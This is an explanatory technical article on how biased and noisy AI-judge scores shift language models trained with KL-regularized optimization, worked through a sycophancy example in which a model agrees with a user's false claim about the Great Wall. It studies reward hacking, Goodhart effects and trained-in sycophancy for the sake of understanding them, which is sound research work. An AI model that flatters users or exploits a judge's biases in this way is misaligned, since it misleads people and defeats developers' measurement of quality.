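# Directional and random judge errors in KL-regularized policy optimization

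## Judge scores, the KL penalty and two kinds of error

KL-regularized policy optimization is a common way to train a language model on feedback. A judge scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The judge is often an AI model too, and its scores contain errors. Some errors consistently favour one kind of response, such as long answers or flattering ones, while others are random. Both kinds can affect the trained model's behaviour, though rarely to the same degree, and a developer who has measured the errors can estimate each effect before training.

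A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The reference policy is the model before optimization, usually a version that already follows instructions. An AI judge is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and grades the response.

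### From a judgement to a reward

The simplest arrangement uses the judge's score directly as the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing and health advice, where a language model scores each response against a written rubric.

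Other developers put a reward model in between: a separate network that learns to predict preferences. The judge, or a human annotator, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then fit a reward r so that the gap between two rewards predicts the pick. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model:

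P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are the two responses. The judge is predicted to pick each response half the time if their rewards are equal, and to pick the one with the higher reward 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1.

A reward model fitted this way can reproduce errors in the comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model tolerates much random mislabelling but is likely to learn a consistent bias towards certain cues, and that more data will not reliably remove it. The paper discusses human raters and takes its evidence from supervised learning, so its claim is more a prediction than a measurement. However, the argument does not depend on the rater being human. By either route, training uses one number per response, the judge score S(x, y).

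### The objective

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For each prompt, with π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the quantity to maximize is

E[S(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over responses y that π produces. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has moved:

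KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero for an unchanged policy. If the trained policy drops responses that made up half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalty is largest where the trained policy often produces text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

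The regularization coefficient β sets how much the objective subtracts from the score for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, it subtracts a tenth of a point per nat, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Some papers, including Shapira and colleagues', use β for the inverse, so a large value means a weak penalty.) *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a value of β means little without the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. The policy that maximizes the objective is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted towards high scores.

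The KL penalty discourages movement away from the reference policy because the judge's scores are only trustworthy on familiar text. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the damage from reward errors by keeping the policy near the kind of responses on which the reward model was trained. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, over-optimized models produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

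Most training on human preferences still uses the penalty, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the makers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, left it out, as do many recipes for training reasoning. His own group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. Lambert links the change partly to rewards that a program can verify, which are harder to over-optimize than a reward model. With β at zero, the objective doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, so the limit has to come from the length of the run and the details of the algorithm.

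### Splitting the score

A simple model of the judge separates the two kinds of error:

S = V + b·f + ε

V is the response's true quality, on the same scale as the scores. The variable f equals 1 if the response has a certain trait and 0 if it does not. A trait is any property that someone could check for, such as exceeding 300 words or praising itself. The directional error b is the average amount by which the judge scores responses with the trait above their true quality, and it can be negative. The random error ε averages zero and depends on neither quality nor traits.

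Wang and colleagues write a judge's score in nearly the same way, as true reward plus a bias term plus noise, and their training experiments add a bonus of known size for one trait at a time. Real judges have several biases at once. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts them into 12 types, and a full model would need a term for each, but one term is enough to show the mechanism. The split between bias and noise also matches a distinction that Gupta and Joshi (2026) use in *Checking the Checkers* to organize 58 studies of faulty automatic scorers. A policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on a property of the response by producing that property more often, but it can't trigger random error this way.

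A judge that overscores every response to a prompt by the same amount has no directional error in this sense. If it adds 0.2 to each score, the expected score of every possible policy rises by 0.2 and the KL term stays the same, so the same policy remains optimal. The bonus can even vary from prompt to prompt, because only score differences between responses to the same prompt matter. The Bradley–Terry fit also depends only on the difference between two rewards. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, removes the constant explicitly by subtracting the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt from each score in the group.

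A difference in overall harshness, one of the most conspicuous differences between judges, therefore need not affect training. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges mark practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 agreed with human marks about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. A gap of that size would decide who passes an exam, but if it were the same for every essay, it would not affect a policy trained on the scores. The gap was only partly uniform. Recalibrating the judges against human marks removed the average offset but left disagreements particular to each judge, which can influence training.

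Likewise, a trait bonus has no effect on a prompt where every response has the trait or none does. For example, a judge that scores polite responses too highly does no harm on a prompt where all the responses are polite.

### Fresh noise and frozen noise

Random error comes in two forms. Fresh noise changes each time the same response is scored, so averaging several scores reduces it. For example, someone timing a runner with a stopwatch presses the button a little early or late, by a different amount each time. Frozen noise stays the same when the response is scored again, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If a clerk misprices a shop's tins at random, some too high and some too low, with no pattern by brand or size, scanning the same tin again gives the same wrong price.

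AI judges make many random errors, which differ each time they score the same answer. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges repeat their assessments. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the most self-consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a similar test on 39 tables, each with eight successive attempts at transcription. Three scorings of the same attempt agreed exactly 68.6% of the time. The discrepancies were typically small, but small errors can easily change the winner when candidates are close in quality, and the top-scoring attempts were the same in all three passes for only 16 of the 39 tables.

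Frozen error shows up when repeated scores converge on a wrong value. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two scorings per essay met a conventional standard of repeatability, but on most of the essay sets, averaging more scorings did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained human marker. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore separates a judge's agreement with itself from its agreement with people. The error that remains after averaging is a mixture of frozen noise and directional error, and repeated scoring alone cannot distinguish them because both survive it.

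A trained reward model is normally a fixed function that returns the same score for the same text, so its random error is frozen, including any it picked up from fresh noise in the judge's comparisons. This matters for training because a response that scores too high through frozen error will do so again the next time the policy produces it, whereas fresh error favors different responses each time.

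### Two ways for a score to part from quality

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which are relevant to judge errors.

Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the gap between the measure and the goal. If the score is quality plus noise, a response with a very high score probably has both high quality and positive noise, so its quality is, on average, lower than its score.

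Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual cases, where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it does in ordinary cases. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to its design speed but read too low in a hurricane.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate, because data from ordinary cases are a poor guide to a sharp change outside their range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

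### An example in numbers

A judge may score responses too highly for agreeing with the user. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and asks why it stands out so well. Some responses correct the mistake and others go along with it. The trait f equals 1 if the response agrees with the user's mistaken view. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Lambert's *Lecture 9* recounts how OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that endorsed nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. The training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

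| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Range of scores | roughly 0 to 1 |
| Share of reference responses that agree with the mistaken view | 10% |
| Directional error b | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of true quality V | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of random error ε | 0.2 |

Quality and noise both follow bell curves, and quality has the same distribution among agreeing and correcting responses. Assuming equal quality isolates the effect of the bonus, but it also makes sycophancy easier to produce. In practice, an agreeing response to this prompt is worse than a correcting one, so the bonus would first have to make up the difference.

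On these numbers, the noise looks like the bigger problem. It makes the judge put two responses in the wrong order a quarter of the time, even when neither has the trait. The bonus has a subtler effect. When an agreeing response and a correcting one are equally good, the judge prefers the agreeing one 64% of the time instead of 50%. Someone auditing the judge on reference responses would find a correlation of 0.70 between score and quality. Removing the bonus entirely would raise it to 0.71, whereas removing the noise would raise it to 0.99.

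Studies of trained models, however, suggest the opposite. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a scorer's errors matters more than their rate. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a judge's patterned errors are the ones that generalize in the model trained on its scores, in particular its rejections of correct responses for a recognizable reason. Why can a bonus half the size of the noise, and almost undetectable in an audit, affect the trained policy more than the noise does?

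## Calculating the shift caused by a directional error

Training converts differences in score into ratios of probability, so a small bonus can have a large effect. The exact formula for the policy that maximizes the objective gives the size of the effect.

### Deriving the reward-tilted optimum

For a single prompt, the objective, summed over all possible responses, is

Σ π(y) S(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

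Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, find the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximizing a quantity under a constraint. The multiplier λ enforces the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

L = Σ π(y) S(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + λ(Σ π(y) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each π(y) is zero, which gives one equation per response:

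S(y) − β(log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + S(y)/β + c

where c = λ/β − 1 is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides turns the sum into a product, with c as a constant factor. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, that factor has to be 1/Z:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(S(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(S/β)]

E₀ is the average over responses from the reference policy. The reward-tilted optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(S/β). Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it by 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

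A zero derivative could also mark a minimum. Shapira and colleagues rule this out with an identity that holds for any policy π (their formulas appear here converted from the inverse β):

E[S] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The right-hand side is therefore largest when π equals π*, and any other policy lowers it by β times that policy's KL divergence from π*.

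Real training only approximates this optimum. Shapira and colleagues point out that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, should come close if it runs almost to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider the formula a reasonable model even of runs without a KL penalty, because training starts at the reference policy and usually stops well before convergence, so the policy stays close to the reference. Such runs have no β to put into the formula, so this argument supports the predicted direction of a shift better than its predicted size.

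Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = π₀(y) / π₀(y′) · exp((S(y) − S(y′)) / β)

At the optimum, two responses with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this property in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where the 50 rewarded actions lay in two separate regions. GRPO with any positive KL penalty kept using both regions, while a self-distillation method, whose optimum lacks this property, collapsed onto one.

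The policy depends on the size of the gap between two scores as well as its sign. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. An audit that checks only rankings would miss this difference.

### From one response to a whole trait

Agreement with the user is a trait that a huge number of possible responses share. Let p be the share of reference responses with the trait. Adding up π* over the responses with the trait, and separately over those without it, gives

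P*(f = 1) = p · m₁ / Z and P*(f = 0) = (1 − p) · m₀ / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(S/β) over reference responses with the trait, and m₀ is the same average over those without it. The odds of the trait, meaning its probability divided by the probability of its absence, are then

P*(f = 1) / P*(f = 0) = p / (1 − p) · m₁ / m₀

With S = V + b·f + ε, every response that has the trait carries the same factor exp(b/β), which comes out of the average:

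m₁ = exp(b/β) · E₀[exp((V + ε)/β) | f = 1]

m₀ = E₀[exp((V + ε)/β) | f = 0]

Suppose the trait is unrelated to quality, in the sense that V has the same distribution with and without it. The random error ε doesn't depend on the trait either. The two remaining averages are then equal and cancel, which leaves a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × exp(b/β)

In the Great Wall example, 10% of reference responses agree with the user's mistake, so the old odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. The bonus b is 0.1. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of exp(b/β) = exp(1), or 2.72, to 0.30, so 23% of responses now agree with the mistake.

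| β | Factor on the odds, exp(b/β) | Share of responses that agree | KL divergence due to the new share (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.65 | 15.5% | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.025 | 54.6 | 86% | 1.58 |

Each halving of β squares the factor. Training against the same judge, with its almost undetectable bias, produces a model that is occasionally sycophantic at β = 0.2 and sycophantic most of the time at β = 0.025.

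Adding a bonus b to the score multiplies the trait's odds because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability changes. The bonus adds b/β to the trait's log-odds, so an extra 0.1 points of score raises the log-odds by the same amount whether the trait started out common or rare.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief about which responses are good, the score as evidence, and the optimum as the updated belief. Evidence multiplies the odds in Bayes' rule, so a bonus of 0.1 at β = 0.025 has the same effect as evidence that favours agreement by 55 to 1, although the judge has no such evidence.

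The bonus does not average out across agreeing responses because it is the same for all of them. Random error varies between responses, so it makes some agreeing responses more likely and others less likely, and it does the same to correcting responses. If both groups are large, exp(ε/β) has nearly the same average in each, and the noise nearly cancels in the ratio m₁/m₀. This is the main reason a bonus half the size of the noise can change the rate of sycophancy more than the noise does.

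The penalty for this shift is also small. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) groups responses into classes and uses the chain rule for KL divergence to split the total divergence into a part between classes and a part within them. A bonus for a trait changes only the balance between responses with and without it, not the relative probabilities within each group. Moving the share of agreeing responses from 10% to 23% adds 0.07 nats of divergence, which is a penalty of 0.007 points at β = 0.1, and raises the score by an undeserved 0.013 points.

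A negative b reduces the share of agreeing responses, from 10% to 0.2% when b = −0.1 and β = 0.025. The odds are divided by 54.6 instead of multiplied by it, but the policy's output changes much less, because a trait that starts at 10% can lose at most 10 percentage points and can gain up to 90. Overscoring an uncommon fault can therefore do more damage than underscoring it by the same amount.

Process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of the whole response, are known to overscore. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that they often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. One such model, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognized 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the problem partly to unbalanced training data. In one widely used set, 73% of the labelled steps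 are correct, though only 14% of full solutions are. The tilted optimum for a single step has the same exponential form, and they warn that this form makes the policy highly sensitive to overestimated scores.

### The shift in any behaviour

The exp(b/β) rule covers one trait under one assumption about quality. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for any bounded statistic g of a response, such as whether it agrees with the user or how many words it has (up to some maximum). Under the tilted optimum, the average of g is E₀[g · exp(S/β)] / Z. Subtracting the reference average E₀[g], and remembering that Z is itself E₀[exp(S/β)], gives

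E*[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(S/β)) / Z

The covariance Cov₀ measures how strongly g and exp(S/β) vary together among reference responses. A behaviour becomes more common if and only if it tends to occur in responses where exp(S/β) is high, whatever the reason. The formula is exact at every β and requires only samples from the reference policy and their scores.

The calculation also covers behaviours that the judge doesn't reward. Suppose that 80% of agreeing responses and 30% of correcting ones open with praise for the question, and that praise is otherwise unrelated to the score. At β = 0.1, the share of responses that open with praise rises from 35% to about 42%, because agreeing responses, which open with praise more often, become more common.

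The covariance can be negative, so the theorem does not imply that training must make a model more sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, also interprets the result to mean that the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparison data. It adds that a response can be polite or admit uncertainty without endorsing a false premise. The definition of the trait also affects the calculation, since a detector that counts politeness as agreement would give the wrong p and b.

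For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance formula becomes

P*(f = 1) − p = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the running example at β = 0.1, p(1 − p) is 0.09. Dividing m₁, m₀ and Z by m₀ gives 2.72, 1 and 1.17. The shift is 0.09 × 1.72 / 1.17, or 13 percentage points, which matches the table.

When β is large compared with the spread of the scores, exp(S/β) is close to 1 + S/β, and the formula simplifies again:

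P*(f = 1) − p ≈ p(1 − p) · (mean score with the trait − mean score without it) / β

Only the gap between two averages matters in this weak-tilt form, so it is convenient for quick estimates. Shapira and colleagues prove that a sufficiently weak tilt makes the trait more common if this gap, suitably averaged over prompts, is positive. (They describe a weak tilt as the case of small β because their notation inverts β.) The estimate is good at β = 0.2, where it gives 14.5% instead of the correct 15.5%. It becomes less accurate as optimization strengthens, giving 19% instead of 23% at β = 0.1, and badly understates the risk at β = 0.025, where it gives 46% instead of 86%.

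A strong tilt can reverse the direction of the shift. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every response with the trait gets the same score, while the others usually score lower but occasionally much higher. For example, suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 99% of correcting responses score 0 and 1% score 2. Agreement scores 0.98 points more on average, and a weak tilt makes it more common. Below a β of about 0.22, however, the rare correcting responses that score 2 dominate the comparison of m₁ and m₀, and agreement becomes less common than in the reference policy. A developer who knows only the average gap can't predict the outcome, because it depends on the upper tail of the scores.

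### When a favoured trait barely moves, or falls

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the reference responses have the trait, and it shrinks to zero as the share approaches 0% or 100%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes hardly becomes more sycophantic. If 0.1% of reference responses agree with the mistake, the bonus raises the share to only 0.27% at β = 0.1.

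A strong tilt can make even a rare trait a problem. At β = 0.025, the same trait increases fifty-fold to 5.2%, from a level that an audit of a few hundred responses would probably miss.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this dependence on the reference policy as a flaw of the method. The paper compares two responses at β = 1, where the trained policy matches the reward model's preference only if the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. For instance, if the reward model prefers a response with a probability of 80% but the reference policy produces it only 10% of the time, the trained policy produces it 31% of the time. Dependence on the reference policy is harmful when the reward is correct, but it also gives some protection against a mistaken reward.

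The calculation has to use the share p of agreeing responses on each prompt, not the average over prompts, because the same average can produce different shifts. If the reference policy agrees with the user in 10% of its responses to every prompt, the bonus raises agreement to 23% at β = 0.1. If it always agrees on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, the average is also 10%, but the bonus has no effect. Estimating p therefore takes several responses per prompt.

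A trait can also correlate with real quality. Let d be the average quality of responses with the trait minus the average quality of those without it. If the two quality distributions differ only by this shift, the factor on the odds becomes exp((b + d)/β). At β = 0.1, training with an unbiased judge (b = 0) would still raise a trait's frequency from 10% to 23% if responses with the trait were better by 0.1 points. An increase in a trait during training is therefore not evidence of a biased judge. Lamparth and colleagues stress that surface features such as length often carry some information about quality, so a judge that rewards length may be partly right.

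The opposite case is more realistic for sycophancy. Suppose agreeing responses are worse by 0.15 points, but the judge gives them a bonus of 0.1. These responses then score 0.05 points lower on average, and at β = 0.1 their share falls from 10% to 6.3%. With an unbiased judge, the share would have fallen to 2.4%, so the bias makes the trained model more than twice as sycophantic as it should be. A developer who compares the model before and after training might still conclude that the bias is harmless, because sycophancy has declined.

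The best way to measure the effect of a judge's error is to compare the trained policy with one trained without the error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* compares the optimal policies for two reward models that differ only in whether the preference data contain a distortion. If both policies have the same reference policy and the same β, the odds of one response against another differ between them by a factor of exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the distortion's effect on the gap between the two responses' rewards. According to the paper, however, the change in a whole trait depends on how the rewards vary across all responses.

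This difficulty disappears if the distortion is a constant bonus. The exp(b/β) rule then holds exactly for the whole trait, even if the trait is related to quality. The odds at 6.3% are 2.72 times the odds at 2.4%. The assumption that the trait is unrelated to quality is needed only to treat the trait as equally common under the policy trained without the bonus and the reference policy.

### From tilted preferences to a score gap

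Where a judge compares pairs instead of giving scores, b isn't directly visible. The bias appears as a tilt in how often the judge picks the response with the trait, and the reward model converts the tilt into a gap in scores. Shapira and colleagues calculate the conversion from mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response and one correcting response. For each mixed pair, take the probability P that the judge picks the agreeing response, convert it to log-odds, and average over pairs drawn from the reference policy:

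B = E[log(P / (1 − P))]

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of picking one response over another equal the difference between their rewards. So if the reward model fits the comparisons exactly, B is the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. This difference also determines the shift under a weak tilt.

A small directional error can substantially change a policy's behaviour. *Rater State Bias* gives a hypothetical case in which raters make a fifth of their judgements under conditions that raise their preference for a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points. Their overall preference rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap grows by log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. If that gap separated all agreeing responses from all correcting ones, the share of agreeing responses would rise from 10% to 27% at β = 0.1. These figures are illustrative because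 nobody has measured such a shift in raters, but the same calculation applies to a directional error from any source.

More data will not remove such a tilt, and correlation between raters makes it harder to detect but no smaller. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Fitting a reward model to the judge's comparisons also changes the scale of the rewards. In the running example, the judge picks the agreeing response 64% of the time when both are equally good. If the noise is fresh, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.57, compared with a bonus of only 0.1 in the judge's own scores. Small differences in quality grow by a similar factor, so the bonus stays about the same size relative to them. But a developer who kept β at 0.1 would unintentionally apply a far stronger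 tilt, raising the share of agreeing responses to 97% instead of 23%.

A win rate can be misleading because B averages log-odds, not probabilities. Shapira and colleagues prove that a judge can pick the agreeing response in most mixed pairs even when agreeing responses have a lower learned reward on average. For example, suppose nine in ten agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons with correcting responses, and the remaining tenth win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but the average reward gap is −0.09, so the weak-tilt formula predicts a fall in sycophancy. Yet if all correcting responses have the same reward, the exact formula gives a rise from 10% to 13% at β = 1, because training nearly eliminates the agreeing responses that win 1% of the time and makes the other agreeing responses more common. The average gap gives the right direction only when β is above about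 10, which is a very weak tilt for rewards on this scale.

The conversion also assumes that a single score per response can explain all of the judge's preferences, but judges can be inconsistent in ways that no set of scores reproduces. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting rewards are 0.07 lower for agreement. They show that the true gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the pick probabilities, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. If those probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of 2 percentage points can offset a tilt of up to 0.22. A measured tilt of 0.12 would then be too small to guarantee that the reward model favours agreement.

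## Calculating what random error does to the same policy

The random error in the Great Wall example has a standard deviation of 0.2, twice the bonus for agreement. Its effect depends on whether training averages the error before or after applying the exponential in exp(S/β). Fresh noise is averaged first, so positive and negative errors offset each other. With frozen noise, the exponential is applied first, and positive errors raise the weights of responses more than equal negative errors lower them. The outcome then depends on whether the resulting net increase is the same for every kind of response. Calculations without a named source are original and follow directly from the tilt formula.

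### Fresh noise affects the gradient but not the optimum

The objective contains the expected score, and with fresh noise this expectation covers the noise as well as the responses. The average score of a response y over many scorings is

E[S(y)] = V(y) + b·f(y) + E[ε] = V(y) + b·f(y)

Fresh noise that averages zero for each response doesn't change a policy's expected score, and the KL term doesn't contain the score. Every policy therefore has the same objective value as it would with a noiseless judge, and the same policy is optimal. At β = 0.1, the share of agreeing responses rises from 10% to 23% whether the standard deviation of the noise is 0, 0.2 or 2. The result also holds if the noise is larger for some responses than for others.

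Fresh noise does make the optimum harder to reach. A training algorithm can't compute the expected score, so it draws some responses, scores them, and makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. Noise sometimes gives the worse response a higher score, and the algorithm then reinforces it. In a basic policy-gradient method, the variance of an update is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores. Quality and noise each contribute 0.04 to the score variance in the running example, so the noise doubles it. The developer then needs about twice as many responses per update for the same precision. Scoring each response four times and averaging would cut the noise's contribution to 0.01.

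Updates would fluctuate even with a perfect judge, because each group of responses is a random sample. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this effect to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. In its model of GRPO, noisy rewards mainly change the size of the fluctuations.

The result depends on the algorithm using the scores unaltered. For example, if the judge's scale stops at 1, a response with a true quality of 1 gets an average score of 0.92, because the cap removes the upward errors and keeps the downward ones.

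GRPO can cause a similar problem because its usual form also divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. In the running example, noise increases that standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.28, so the division shrinks differences in quality to 71% of what they would be with a noiseless judge. This has the same effect as raising β by 41%.

### Frozen noise cancels between large groups

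With frozen noise, the optimum reweights each response by exp(ε/β) along with the rest of its score. If the error is independent of quality and of the trait, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

m₁ = exp(b/β) · E₀[exp(V/β) | f = 1] · E₀[exp(ε/β)]

m₀ = E₀[exp(V/β) | f = 0] · E₀[exp(ε/β)]

The factor E₀[exp(ε/β)] appears in both lines, so it cancels in the ratio m₁/m₀, and the odds of the trait are the same as with a noiseless judge. The same argument works for any other division of the responses, such as quality above or below 0.7. At a fixed β, frozen noise therefore changes neither the frequency of any trait nor the distribution of quality.

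For normally distributed errors, the factor is exp(σ²/(2β²)), which is 7.4 at β = 0.1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging exp(r/β) over an uncertain reward r is equivalent to adding σ²/(2β) to its mean. Here that is 0.2 points, twice the bonus for agreement. But every response to the prompt gets the same 0.2 points, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that a uniform bonus leaves the optimum unchanged.

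The cancellation requires many responses in each group. At β = 0.1, the standard deviation of exp(ε/β) across responses is 7.3 times its mean, so a group needs about 5,000 equally likely responses for its average to come within roughly 10% of the expected value. At β = 0.05, it needs about 900 million. An open-ended prompt may have that many plausible responses, but a yes-or-no question does not.

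Suppose the user asks for a one-word answer, and the reference policy gives the mistaken "yes" 10% of the time. The judge gives no bonus for agreement, and the two answers count as equally good, as before. The gap between their frozen errors has a standard deviation of 0.28, so at β = 0.1 the odds of "yes" often change by a factor of 10 or more, up or down. Across many such prompts, the errors favour "yes" as often as "no". But a 10% share can rise by up to 90 percentage points and fall by at most 10, so on average it rises to 25%, slightly more than the 23% that the bonus produces. An unbiased judge can therefore make a rare answer much more common if there are few possible answers.

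### The cost in KL divergence

Frozen noise also has a cost when the cancellation is perfect, because the optimum favours responses with positive errors, and this moves the policy further from the reference. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², tilting raises their mean by s²/β. The divergence is then

KL(π* ‖ π₀) = E*[S]/β − log Z = (μ + s²/β)/β − (μ/β + s²/(2β²)) = s²/(2β²)

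Quality and noise are independent, so their variances add, and the divergence splits into σ_V²/(2β²) for quality and σ_ε²/(2β²) for noise. This leaves out the bonus, which adds very little. At β = 0.1 in the running example, each part is 2 nats. The quality part improves the responses by 0.4 points, while the noise part raises the score by another 0.4 points without improving them. A developer watching the judge's scores sees a gain of 0.8 points, twice the real improvement.

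These figures assume that the bell curves have no endpoints. If the average score started at 0.5, it would end at 1.3, above the top of the scale. A real judge's scores are capped, which would reduce both gains. The approximation is more realistic at β = 0.2, where quality and noise each add 0.2 points and account for half a nat of KL divergence.

The shortfall of quality below score is regressional Goodhart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for independent quality and noise that both follow bell curves:

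E[V | S = s] = E[V] + (s − E[V] − E[ε]) · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_ε²)

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a response that scores 0.4 above average has an expected quality only 0.2 above average. Gao and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that optimization is divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. The formula applies to the tilted optimum because, apart from the bonus, tilting reweights all responses with the same score equally, which changes the mix of scores but not the average quality at each score.

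According to the formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality. In some of Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality eventually fell, and they concluded that independent noise of this kind could not be the only cause. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result without assuming bell curves. If the error is independent of quality, neither has heavy tails (relatively common extreme values), and quality has no upper limit, expected quality at the optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. Heavy-tailed errors can break this guarantee, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also explains.

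Noise reduces the quality gain if the developer fixes the divergence instead of β. Some training systems do this by adjusting β during the run to keep the divergence near a target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on what a divergence of K nats can achieve when quality follows a bell curve. For any positive number t, the gain in quality is at most K/t + t·σ_V²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ_V, which gives

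quality gain ≤ σ_V · √(2K)

Tilting with a noiseless judge reaches this limit exactly. With frozen noise, part of the divergence goes to selecting lucky errors, and the gain becomes

quality gain = σ_V · √(2K) · σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_ε²)

With a budget of 4 nats, quality would improve by 0.57 points under a noiseless judge but improves by only 0.40 under the noisy one. The last factor, 0.71, is the correlation between score and quality once the bonus is removed. Measuring this correlation in an audit therefore gives the fraction of the possible gain that remains at a fixed budget.

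Removing noise at a fixed budget also increases the effect of the directional error. With the noisy judge, a budget of 4 nats corresponds to β = 0.1, and 23% of responses agree with the mistake. Without the noise, the same budget allows β to fall to 0.071. The bonus then multiplies the odds of agreement by 4.1 instead of 2.7, and the share of agreeing responses rises to 31%. The model becomes more sycophantic even though its responses are better on average.

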